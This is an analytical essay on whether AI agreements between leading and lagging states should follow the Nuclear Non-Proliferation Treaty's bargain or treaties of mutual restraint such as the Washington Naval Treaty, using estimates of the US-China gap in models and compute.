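# Nonproliferation bargains and mutual restraint as models for AI agreements between unequal powers

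## Two kinds of agreement and the present gap between AI powers

An international agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI) can take two forms. In a nonproliferation bargain, the states that lead in a technology keep it, the others agree to do without it, and the leaders give them something in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the usual example. In mutual restraint, every party, including the strongest, limits its own development, stock or use of the technology. The limits need not be equal. A treaty that lets one navy keep more battleships than another is still mutual restraint, as long as the larger navy must keep fewer than it otherwise would have.

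Both kinds of agreement can join unequal parties, here called leaders and laggards. A leader is a state whose developers have the most capable AI systems, or which controls the inputs needed to build them. A laggard is any state behind the leader, whether it trails by a few months or has no AI industry at all. The term is not meant as a criticism.

### One question that separates the two forms

An agreement is mutual restraint if it requires the strongest party to stop building, holding or using the technology in ways it otherwise would. Lost money or sales don't count, because almost any agreement costs the leader some of either and would then qualify as mutual restraint.

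The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, which is a policy of denial rather than either kind of agreement. American chip companies lose revenue, but the restraint is not mutual because American AI developers go on building systems as large as they like. China never agreed to the restrictions and gets nothing for them, so they are not a nonproliferation bargain either. They could become one half of a bargain if China accepted them in exchange for something it wanted.

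A treaty cap on training runs can restrain the leading AI power too, depending on where negotiators set the cap and whether they exempt the leader. Training is the stage at which a developer produces an AI model by processing enormous amounts of data on thousands of chips. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines the NATO countries and China agreeing to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train one AI. If American developers were planning runs above that limit, they would have to give them up, and the treaty would be mutual restraint. A cap higher than anything the leader plans to do would not restrain the leader, and a cap that exempts the leader would be nonproliferation. Finke points out that even a tight cap would not stop AI progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained under it.

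Now suppose the leader promises to share its models with everyone. There is again no mutual restraint, because the leader doesn't stop any of its own work. An unconditional promise is a gift, and the recipients may well use it to speed up their own AI programmes. It becomes a nonproliferation bargain only if the recipients agree, in return, not to build the most advanced systems themselves.

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, uses a more common division, sorting arms control by the stage of a weapon's life at which it applies. Nonproliferation regimes block access to the underlying technology. Bans leave the technology open but prohibit states from developing, producing or stockpiling the weapon, while arms-limitation treaties permit production and cap the quantity. Other agreements restrict use in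 war. Bans, caps and rules on use all count here as mutual restraint if the states that have the weapon join. Mutual restraint can also arise tacitly, without a written agreement.

The two kinds of agreement also give the parties different reasons to comply. Under mutual restraint, each side holds back in return for the other doing the same, and either can stop. CNAS stresses this point, arguing that in wartime the fear of retaliation in kind restrains armies far more than international disapproval does. Under a nonproliferation bargain the leader is not holding back, so the laggard has to be offered something else in return. The laggard's only counter-threat is to restart its own programme, and that threat is weaker the further behind it has fallen.

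### Terms needed later

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time, so a model that qualified a year ago may not qualify now. Developers train and run these systems with compute, or processing power, which comes mainly from specialised chips. Analysts often count compute in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used chip from the American designer Nvidia. Training produces weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, while others keep the weights to themselves and sell access over the internet. The difference between chips and weights matters greatly for a treaty because chips are bulky, expensive objects that somebody can count, while weights are a file.

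Verification is how parties check whether the others are keeping an agreement. They can use formal inspections or their own intelligence services. According to CNAS, the standing difficulty is that the openness needed to reassure a rival may also reveal a state's weak points.

Verification deals with cheating in the present, while the commitment problem concerns promises that fail to persuade because everyone can see that their maker will later gain by breaking them. Suppose a landlord tells a tenant, without a written lease, that he will keep the rent low for ten years if she renovates the kitchen at her own expense. He may mean it. But once the new kitchen is in, he could let the flat to somebody else at a higher rent. The tenant can foresee this, so she doesn't renovate, and both end up worse off than if he had been able to bind himself.

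A state that gives up frontier AI in return for later access has to keep its side of the deal first, and the leader is tempted to break the deal afterwards. No court can force a great power to keep its word. Some researchers have proposed hardware that would let each signatory shut down the others' AI infrastructure. Finke assumes that nobody has such a switch, and concludes that the main reason to comply would be the damage to a violator's reputation. This is a fairly weak incentive. He adds that reputation is especially valuable if states with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which he considers uncertain.

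### The gap in months

Finke argues that the incentives of states entering an agreement may "depend sensitively" on the gap between the leading state and the next one. He puts this gap at about seven months, a figure from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into a single capability index. Since 2023, every model at the top of that index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

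In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it considered the most capable Chinese model to that date. CAISI put it about eight months behind the frontier because its results were close to those of GPT-5, which the American company OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own report had claimed rough parity with much newer American models. CAISI belongs to the government of the leading state, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that it probably has a political agenda. Still, CAISI's estimate is only one month from Epoch's average, so any bias has not changed it much.

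More recent figures are similar. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, cites an Epoch comparison that puts the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic. It also gives an estimate of nine months if American developers succeed in blocking distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. The UK's AI Security Institute gives a range at the low end. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the institute found leading Chinese open-weight models level with closed models that were four to seven months older, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that the best open-weight models from any country have been about four months behind closed ones since January 2026.

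Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models vary widely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the gap "has closed almost completely", and Business Today (2026) gives the report's figure for the American lead in March as 2.7 per cent. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a similar result from Bloomberg Intelligence, which compared scores on the LiveBench benchmark after DeepSeek released a new model in September and found 81.1 for DeepSeek and 83.4 for Anthropic. Tom's Hardware reports a much larger gap on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where the best public American model scores 65 points and the best Chinese one 47, a shortfall of 28 per cent.

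Percentages like these depend as much on the test as on the models. Strong models get similar scores near the top of a test that has become too easy for them, and Stanford HAI itself warns that AI progress is outpacing the evaluations. Measuring the gap in months is more useful to a negotiator, since it shows roughly how long a lead would last if the leader stopped improving. But these comparisons use publicly released models, so they miss whatever a developer is keeping in-house.

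The gap also varies by field. DeepSeek V4 nearly matched the best American models in mathematics, but Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was far behind them in cyberattack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes joint British and American tests in July 2026 in which models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code. The leading American models, running without their usual safeguards, averaged 76.2 per cent and took full control of the target in 20 cases. Kimi K3 averaged 32.2 per cent and never took full control. This gap is considerably wider than the average, and it is the one that matters if an agreement is meant to keep cyberweapons from spreading.

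The gap is about seven months, with a plausible range of four to nine. It is less clear whether the gap is growing. CAISI sees it widening, the British institute saw it narrowing, and The Decoder points to the Artificial Analysis index as evidence that it has stayed roughly constant.

### The gap in chips

The gap in compute is much larger. In *The AI Balance of Power*, a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) essay, Segal puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, at about 75 per cent in May 2025, and China's at 15 per cent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, from October 2026, uses customs records and domestic production to estimate that the United States has received 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, including the chips China makes itself.

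Measured by ownership, Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while Google alone held roughly a quarter. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch's median estimate of the smuggling is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would raise the Chinese share to 8 or 9 per cent. *Compute Forecast*, from the scenario project Europe 2031, converts Epoch's ownership data into electrical power and arrives at about 11 per cent, presumably because the chips in China do less work per watt. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that counts of Chinese computing clusters are lower bounds, since much of the country's infrastructure is hard to see from outside. About a tenth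 seems a fair working figure, though the true share may be higher.

China's position is weakest in the supply of new chips. Stanford HAI reports that Nvidia's products account for over 60 per cent of global AI compute and that a single Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips in AI data centres. China's main alternative is Huawei, which Epoch AI expects to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could drop to around 1 per cent by 2028. The memory shortage should ease, as Epoch expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-speed memory as Huawei in 2026 but 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same two years, however, it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine times.

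Part of this gap results from a policy choice in Washington. CFR, which argues for keeping export controls, calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. American control is also less complete than it looks, because it relies on a factory in Taiwan. China has some leverage too. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) lists control over "critical nodes" among China's strengths.

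China's models are only seven months behind America's, even though China has perhaps a seventh of America's compute and its chip output is a few per cent of Nvidia's. The Bloomberg analyst credits Chinese researchers' skill in getting the most out of the hardware they have. Many in the industry suspect distillation, though several Chinese companies deny it. Rented and smuggled chips help as well. It matters a lot which explanation is right, because the leader could partly defend its lead against distillation but not against ingenuity.

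The two measures of the gap disagree, and in any negotiation each side will have reason to cite the one that favors it, without misreporting the facts. Beijing can point to the gap in months, which makes China look like a near-equal entitled to equal limits. Washington can point to the gap in chips, which suggests that the United States can wait.

### Three tiers and two negotiations

Other countries are well behind these two. Segal counts 40 notable AI models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe, and calls the AI world bipolar. JPMorganChase also describes AI as "fundamentally a two-country race". This puts countries in three tiers: the United States, China close behind it, and everyone else.

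Segal divides the third tier into middle powers, such as the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea, which hope to become strong in some part of the supply chain, and developing economies, which have much less to build on. He doubts that even the middle powers could catch up if costs keep rising and AI begins to speed up its own development. Taiwan fits the scheme badly because it has no leading AI developer but makes the chips that the leaders depend on.

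In the first tier, most of the capability belongs to companies. Segal notes that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while federal spending on non-defence AI research was about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025. An American president who signed a limit on AI would be promising how firms that the government does not run will behave, whereas Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command in China.

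China trails the United States in AI but leads everyone else, so "asymmetric" covers two different negotiations. In the first, the United States deals with a single rival that has developers near the frontier and would have to give up something it already has. CNAS considers arms control more feasible when fewer countries need to agree, and it notes that the United States and the Soviet Union concluded several treaties despite their hostility. In the second, the United States, China or both deal with well over a hundred governments, most of which have no frontier programme to close. Such a government might give up the option of ever building one in return for cheap, dependable access to AI. China already has its own models and would probably want much more than access, starting with limits on the United States.

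## What the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty traded

Most governments have already accepted a deal roughly like this. In the NPT of 1968, they agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, while a few states kept theirs. In return, they got a claim on civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear states would negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Diplomats usually credit this trade with keeping the number of nuclear states low. Historians have come to doubt that, and the treaty's text gives some grounds for doubt.

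### Who owes what

These are the main duties, taken from the text in the Centre for International Law's *1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968).

| Article | Who owes the duty | What they owe | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | States with nuclear weapons | Give nobody the weapons or control over them, and help no other state to get them | Immediate |
| II | States without them | Do not make or acquire the weapons, or seek help in making them | Immediate |
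| III | States without them | Accept international inspection of all nuclear material in peaceful use | Open talks within 180 days; agreement in force within 18 months after that |
| III | Every party | Export nuclear material and specialised equipment to states without weapons only under inspection | Immediate |
| IV | Every party, especially those with technology to share | Facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology | None |
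| VI | Every party | Negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and to disarm | "At an early date" for the arms race; none for disarmament |
| X | Any party that wants to leave | Give notice and state its reasons | Three months ahead |

Articles I and II bar latecomers from acquiring nuclear weapons. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so, so no other country can qualify. India, which first tested in 1974, could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons.

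Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which tracks uranium and plutonium in their civilian industries to check that none of it ends up in a bomb. The article restricts what the five nuclear states may export, but it does not require them to admit inspectors.

The treaty also sets firm deadlines only for the states without weapons. Those that joined after the treaty's first 180 days had to open talks with the IAEA by the day they joined. But under Article VI, a nuclear state could negotiate for decades without scrapping a warhead. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the duty to negotiate includes bringing the talks to a conclusion, but its opinion was not binding and set no date.

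The treaty contains no penalties. In practice, if a state hides nuclear material, the IAEA can report that state to the UN Security Council, where each of the five nuclear states has a veto. No comparable body hears complaints that the five are neglecting Article VI. The other parties also cannot tighten that article by themselves, because Article VIII lets any of the five block an amendment.

The treaty's terms make leaving easy. A party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, and it alone judges whether they have. The treaty does not require it to return the reactors it obtained as a member. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

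The NPT is a nonproliferation bargain because it lets the five recognized nuclear-weapon states keep building and holding nuclear weapons. Article VI adds a promise to turn it into mutual restraint but sets no deadline.

### How sharing and disarmament entered the text

The treaty began as an American and Soviet project to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Shaker's history of the negotiations records a first American draft on 17 August 1965 and a Soviet one on 24 September. Both drafts dealt with transferring and acquiring weapons, and the two countries' hardest dispute was over NATO's nuclear arrangements. The United States had been considering a Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several allied countries. The teaching slides of Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) include a 1964 trial of such a mixed crew. The Soviet Union objected to anything that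 might give West Germany a share in controlling nuclear weapons.

The compromise banned the transfer of nuclear weapons or of control over them. It left the United States free to station its own weapons on allied territory, under American control, and to consult its allies about their use. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), by the American research organisation CNA, treats this agreement on nuclear sharing as the step that led to the NPT. It compares the agreement with two other attempts at nuclear cooperation between the great powers: President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal for mutual aerial inspection, which failed, and the test moratorium of 1958 to 1961, which held for a time and then collapsed.

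States without nuclear weapons objected that they were giving something up and getting little in return. In the identical drafts that the superpowers presented in August 1967, disarmament appeared only in the preamble. The article on peaceful nuclear technology gave parties a right to take part in exchanges but obliged no one to supply anything. Mexico and other non-nuclear states pressed for more, and the final text of 1968 contained Article VI, on disarmament, and a duty to facilitate the exchange of equipment and materials as well as information.

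They also won Article V, under which the parties were to make "peaceful nuclear explosions" available for purposes such as digging canals. The treaty's only pricing rule required the charge for these explosions to be as low as possible and to exclude research and development costs, but nobody ever bought one.

The weaker states had some leverage in these talks, because the treaty could not take effect until forty other signatories had ratified it alongside the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. *Into the bargain*, a dissertation on the negotiations from 1958 to 1970, disputes accounts that explain the treaty by American and Soviet dominance. The changes of 1967 and 1968 partly support its argument. Smaller states got new articles into the text but could not get firm dates attached to them.

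*H-Diplo/ISSF Forum, No. 8* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015) collects scholars' reviews of new archival work on the treaty's origins. Gavin concludes that the United States and the Soviet Union acted from a shared interest in keeping nuclear weapons from allies and adversaries alike, and he doubts that either took Articles IV and VI very seriously. Another reviewer, Miller, stresses that the two superpowers made the necessary compromises only after the shock of China's first nuclear test in 1964, even though their nuclear superiority had peaked in the 1950s.

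### Guarantees, pressure and supplier rules

Some of the strongest reasons for not building a bomb lay outside the treaty. Robichaud, a nuclear security specialist, writes in the magazine Asterisk that the United States reaffirmed its promises to defend non-nuclear allies in Europe and Asia, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within its bloc. For a country like Japan or West Germany, American protection was probably worth more than anything in Article IV.

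But this protection conflicted with Article VI, in which the United States had promised the treaty's other members that it would negotiate towards giving up its nuclear arsenal. Gavin points out that a patron needs larger nuclear forces to extend a "nuclear umbrella" over its allies.

Controls on nuclear exports became much stricter after India's nuclear test in 1974. India had not signed the NPT and called its device a peaceful explosive, but the test alerted American officials to the risk that civilian exports could help a country build a bomb. They also worried about their allies France and West Germany, which were competing for reactor orders by offering enrichment and reprocessing, the two technologies that matter most for weapons. Enrichment concentrates the kind of uranium that a bomb needs, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel. West Germany signed a deal of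 this kind with Brazil in 1975.

The exporting countries responded with a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under IAEA inspection. They also formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which set voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports. France was still outside the NPT, but it took part after Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, worked to bring it into the group. According to Miller, Britain and Canada wanted stricter rules than the United States, so the push to restrict exports did not always come from the strongest state.

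*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) suggests that the new rules had an effect. It lists 12 countries that received "sensitive nuclear assistance" between 1945 and 2000, meaning weapons-grade material or help with weapon design, enrichment plants or reprocessing plants. Six of them first received it between 1971 and 1980, each with a Western European country among its suppliers. Western suppliers had largely stopped after that, but Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea first received such assistance after 1980, from China or Pakistan.

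The supplier rules also changed the bargain after many countries had joined. The leading exporters decided among themselves which technologies were too sensitive to sell freely, although Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Nuclear Policy 101 sets out two readings of that right. Under the permissive reading, suppliers must presume a buyer's purposes are peaceful and cannot refuse a sale without clear evidence that the buyer will use the technology for weapons. Under the stricter one, the right covers only activities that have a conceivable civilian use and are open to inspection. Even the stricter reading permits enrichment and reprocessing, so a member can legally come very close to a bomb.

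Sanctions and occasionally force backed up the export rules. The UN authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Robichaud thinks that sanctions have a mixed record against determined governments but that the threat of them deterred others.

### Why there are only nine nuclear states

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Four had the bomb then, and nine have it now. The gap between his warning and today's count is a poor measure of what the treaty achieved, even though it makes the treaty look extremely successful.

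Kennedy was drawing on a secret study from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. Robichaud reports that it listed eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China, India, Israel and South Africa did build them, though not all by that date, and none was a party to the NPT when it did so. Of the others, Australia, Japan and West Germany had American protection. Sweden was neutral, so it is the best evidence on the list that something besides an alliance could persuade a capable country not to build nuclear weapons.

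The forecasts of the time also rested on a weak assumption, shared by many officials, that any country able to build the bomb would do so. By Robichaud's count, about two dozen countries today retain some of the necessary capability but haven't built a bomb, which is evidence against that assumption. So Kennedy's higher figure was probably too high even for a world without the treaty.

Membership figures look better for the NPT. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes as members, but North Korea is the only state that has joined the treaty and later acquired a nuclear weapon. But countries chose whether to join, and many that wanted the bomb stayed out. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all declined at first. The members' record could therefore look good even if the treaty changed few countries' plans.

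Kroenig's statistics give some support to the alliance explanation. He estimated how a country's yearly risk of acquiring nuclear weapons varied with its wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances. His main estimate implies that a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state lowered that risk by about 83 per cent, but the estimate is imprecise and statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds.

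Countries without nuclear weapons also had reasons to restrain one another. A government that signs Article II gives up nuclear weapons, but it also gets the same commitment from any non-nuclear neighbour that signs, with inspectors to check it. This benefit requires no concession from the nuclear-armed states. Robichaud argues that the NPT and the regional nuclear-weapon-free zones helped countries reassure their neighbours and avoid costly local arms races. The first of these zones eventually covered all 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. Argentina and Brazil began building trust through bilateral measures while they were still outside the NPT.

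The treaty is both a nonproliferation bargain between leaders and laggards and a form of mutual restraint among the laggards. That mutual restraint may well account for more of the treaty's success than the bargain with the leaders, which would help explain why Sweden joined without an American guarantee. Robichaud also gives great weight to the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons that grew up around the treaty, although it is hard to separate the norm from countries' practical reasons for following it.

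### Civilian technology as payment and as risk

If suppliers owed other states civilian technology in return for restraint, their assistance policies should have reflected that obligation. Dane Swango, whose research Gavin and colleagues discuss, argues that U.S. policy did not. In his account, Washington conceded little by accepting Article IV. It continued its existing assistance policy and decided whom to help according to "broader U.S. interests", with no particular concern for keeping its side of a bargain.

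Other suppliers also seem to have exported nuclear technology for reasons other than rewarding countries for keeping the treaty. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. It found that suppliers mostly followed their strategic interests, and found very little support for the idea that nonproliferation norms guided them. The archives suggest that money mattered too, at least for the most sensitive exports, since West Germany's motives in Brazil were plainly commercial.

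Still, an offer can be persuasive even if the side making it gives up nothing. *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons 2019) studied how governments decided whether to join nonproliferation agreements and found that access to nuclear technology was an effective inducement. Indonesia, Japan and Egypt all joined the NPT partly to get technology from Western suppliers. West Germany may be another example. American officials supported its uranium enrichment venture with Britain and the Netherlands because they thought this would make West Germany more likely to sign. Gibbons could be right about what the laggards wanted and Swango about what the leader gave up.

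More awkwardly, civilian help may have brought some countries closer to a bomb. In a companion study of the same agreements, *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) found that recipients were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the technical aid that the IAEA gives its members, which is closer to what Article IV describes, and found that states receiving help related to producing and processing nuclear fuel were more likely to seek weapons.

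Neither result proves that the aid was the cause. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help, and statistical controls can only partly correct for secret motives. Two of the five decades in Fuhrmann's data also predate the NPT and its inspections.

Kroenig's estimates are larger, but they concern only sensitive assistance, the most dangerous kinds of help. In his data, which cover 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, such assistance raised the yearly risk that a country would acquire nuclear weapons by 711 per cent, or about eightfold. Some of that increase could reflect which countries asked for help, so he also analysed only the 18 countries that had weapons programmes and still found an increase of 338 per cent. When he compared recipients only with similar countries that had received none, the increase exceeded 1,200 per cent.

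These percentages are based on very few cases. Nine countries acquired the bomb in that period, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance. The result held when Kroenig removed each of the three in turn, but none of them was a member of the NPT when it built its weapons. He also excluded ordinary power and research reactors from his definition of sensitive assistance. His study therefore provides a strong reason not to export enrichment plants, but little evidence about the effect of selling an inspected power station to a treaty member.

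Gibbons explains why countries joined the treaty, while the other studies concern what they did with the technology. The same reactor programme can draw a government into the treaty and leave it with trained engineers if it later decides to build a weapon. Under the NPT, inspectors therefore check how members use the technology. These inspections worked badly at first because they concentrated on the sites that governments had declared. Iraq's secret weapons programme, which came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, led the IAEA to write stricter rules, but these apply only to states that accept them, and about 140 have done so.

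### How the nuclear states kept their side

When the Cold War ended, two decades after the NPT took effect, the United States and the Soviet Union had about 57,000 nuclear weapons between them. By January 2025 all nine nuclear states had 12,241, and the United States and Russia held 90 per cent of these, according to figures in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The combined total for the two largest arsenals had fallen by about four-fifths.

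That reduction is substantial but hard to credit to Article VI. Most of it followed the end of the Cold War and came through agreements between Washington and Moscow. Their earlier talks on limiting missiles also had more to do with their rivalry than with the NPT, since American worry that the Soviets were catching up helped start them. New START, the last treaty limiting the two arsenals, expired in February 2026, and some nuclear states are now adding to their stockpiles.

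At the first review conference, in 1975, states without nuclear weapons harshly criticised the lack of progress on disarmament. Gheorghe quotes Romanian records from that September in which a Chinese vice-premier says Kissinger regarded treaties as pieces of paper that anyone could tear up.

The states without nuclear weapons had their best chance to demand more in 1995. Article X had given the treaty an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. Fixed periods would have let these states periodically threaten to withhold renewal. Instead they agreed to an indefinite extension, along with a stronger review process, a programme that included a ban on nuclear tests, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction (America's Best History). The nuclear states also reaffirmed that they would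 seek to eliminate their arsenals (Timerbaev, 2020).

Much of the 1995 package remains unfinished three decades later. Negotiators completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. The Middle East still has no zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2015 the United States blocked a review conference agreement over a proposal for a meeting on creating one. The non-nuclear states had already given up their main source of leverage in 1995, when they agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely.

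The most recent review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 after its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the final draft forward. The immediate obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran refused to accept it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities.

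Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that the conference failed over a single regional issue, as those of 2015 and 2022 had. This is a fair account, and Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, thinks the parties had come remarkably close to agreement. But by then the draft contained very little on disarmament. The five nuclear states disagreed about testing, China's build-up and the war in Ukraine, yet they worked together to remove commitments to specific steps on their own arsenals.

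According to the United Nations' comparison of the drafts, the final draft dropped earlier language that stressed the urgency of disarmament, criticised the expansion of arsenals, and called for a successor to New START. It also dropped the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the five nuclear states to keep their weapons indefinitely. It kept language urging the nuclear states to ratify the test ban, despite American objections.

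The treaty's 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without agreement, the first such run in the treaty's history, and the last agreed document dates from 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found the parties still divided in November over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned the nuclear states that they were wrong to assume others would keep their obligations regardless of whether the nuclear states kept their own disarmament commitments under Article VI.

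So far, however, the states without nuclear weapons have mostly kept their promises. If disarmament had been their main reason for joining, more of them would probably have left after half a century of disappointment, but only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Most stay because an ally protects them, because they would rather not see a neighbour get the bomb, or because they never wanted it themselves. Governments negotiating with an AI leader would have good reason to demand deadlines, or to insist that the leader go first, because they know this history too, and the leader might conclude from it that it can promise restraint and never deliver.

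## Treaties in which the strong limited themselves

Article VI of the NPT contains no numbers or deadline for disarmament. Other treaties had both, and under some of them the strongest states scrapped weapons they already had or were building. Such treaties have set limits in four ways. Some ban a weapon for everyone, and some set the same ceiling for each party. Others fix a ratio that gives the stronger party a higher ceiling. Still others require all parties to reach the same level, such as zero, so whoever has more must destroy more.

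| Form | Example | Main limit | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban for all | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No developing, producing or stockpiling of biological weapons | Still in force, despite a huge Soviet violation |
| Equal ceilings | New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each for the United States and Russia | Expired in February 2026 |
| Fixed ratio | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleship tonnage of 5:5:3 for the United States, the British Empire and Japan | Lapsed at the end of 1936, after Japan gave notice |
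| Unequal cuts to an equal level | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States withdrew in 2019 |

### The naval ratio

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began building bigger fleets. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Congress approved the largest naval expansion in American history, and Japan's parliament voted for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the naval powers stop building such ships and scrap many of those they had, and he listed the ships by name.

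The treaty of February 1922 capped each country's tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). It allowed 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy (UK Foreign Office, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, 1924). No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions no country could start building a new one for ten years.

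The United States led in money and shipyards more than in ships. Britain at first kept the largest fleet, at 580,450 tons, against 500,650 for the United States and 301,320 for Japan. The United States therefore gave up the chance to outbuild both. President Harding had domestic reasons for this, since Congress was pressing him to hold a conference and he wanted to reassert his leadership over a divided party. He also had a fallback, telling Hughes that if patient talk failed, they would say "God damn you, it's a race!"

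Japanese strategists doubted that 60 per cent of the American tonnage was enough to win a battle in the Pacific, and a faction under Admiral Kato Kanji wanted at least 70. Japan demanded a freeze on Pacific bases in return for accepting less, and the other powers agreed. Article XIX stopped the three powers from building or enlarging bases and fortifications in listed territories, which on the American side included the Philippines and Guam but not Hawaii. An American fleet that crossed the ocean to fight Japan would have no well-equipped base nearby, so Japan's position in its own waters was stronger than the tonnage ratio alone would have made it. Britain gave up less because the freeze applied only east of 110 degrees east, so it could still build at Singapore.

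Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap. To restore the balance, the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two new ones. But Japan lost its alliance with Britain, which a separate treaty replaced with little more than a promise to consult.

Japan gained from the limits on the American fleet. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* credits Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, with seeing that a smaller American fleet would be less of a threat. An unlimited race would have strained Japan's economy and probably left Japan with a fleet less than 60 per cent the size of America's. The Americans had a good idea of how much Japan would concede, because their codebreakers were reading Tokyo's cables.

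The Washington Naval Treaty worked well for several years. Governments scrapped the ships it listed and cut their naval budgets. But the treaty limited only the size and guns of each cruiser, not the total number, so competition shifted to cruisers. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a limit. Another in London in 1930 reached a compromise that gave Japan little more than 60 per cent of American strength in heavy cruisers but delayed the last American ships until 1938, so that Japan would have 72.2 per cent in 1935.

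Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, needed the emperor's help to get this treaty approved. Six weeks later a gunman shot him, and he died the following year. Kato Kanji's faction gradually drove the treaty's supporters from positions of influence in the navy. At the end of 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. It now wanted parity, which the United States and Britain refused, and on 15 January 1936 the Japanese delegates walked out of a second London conference.

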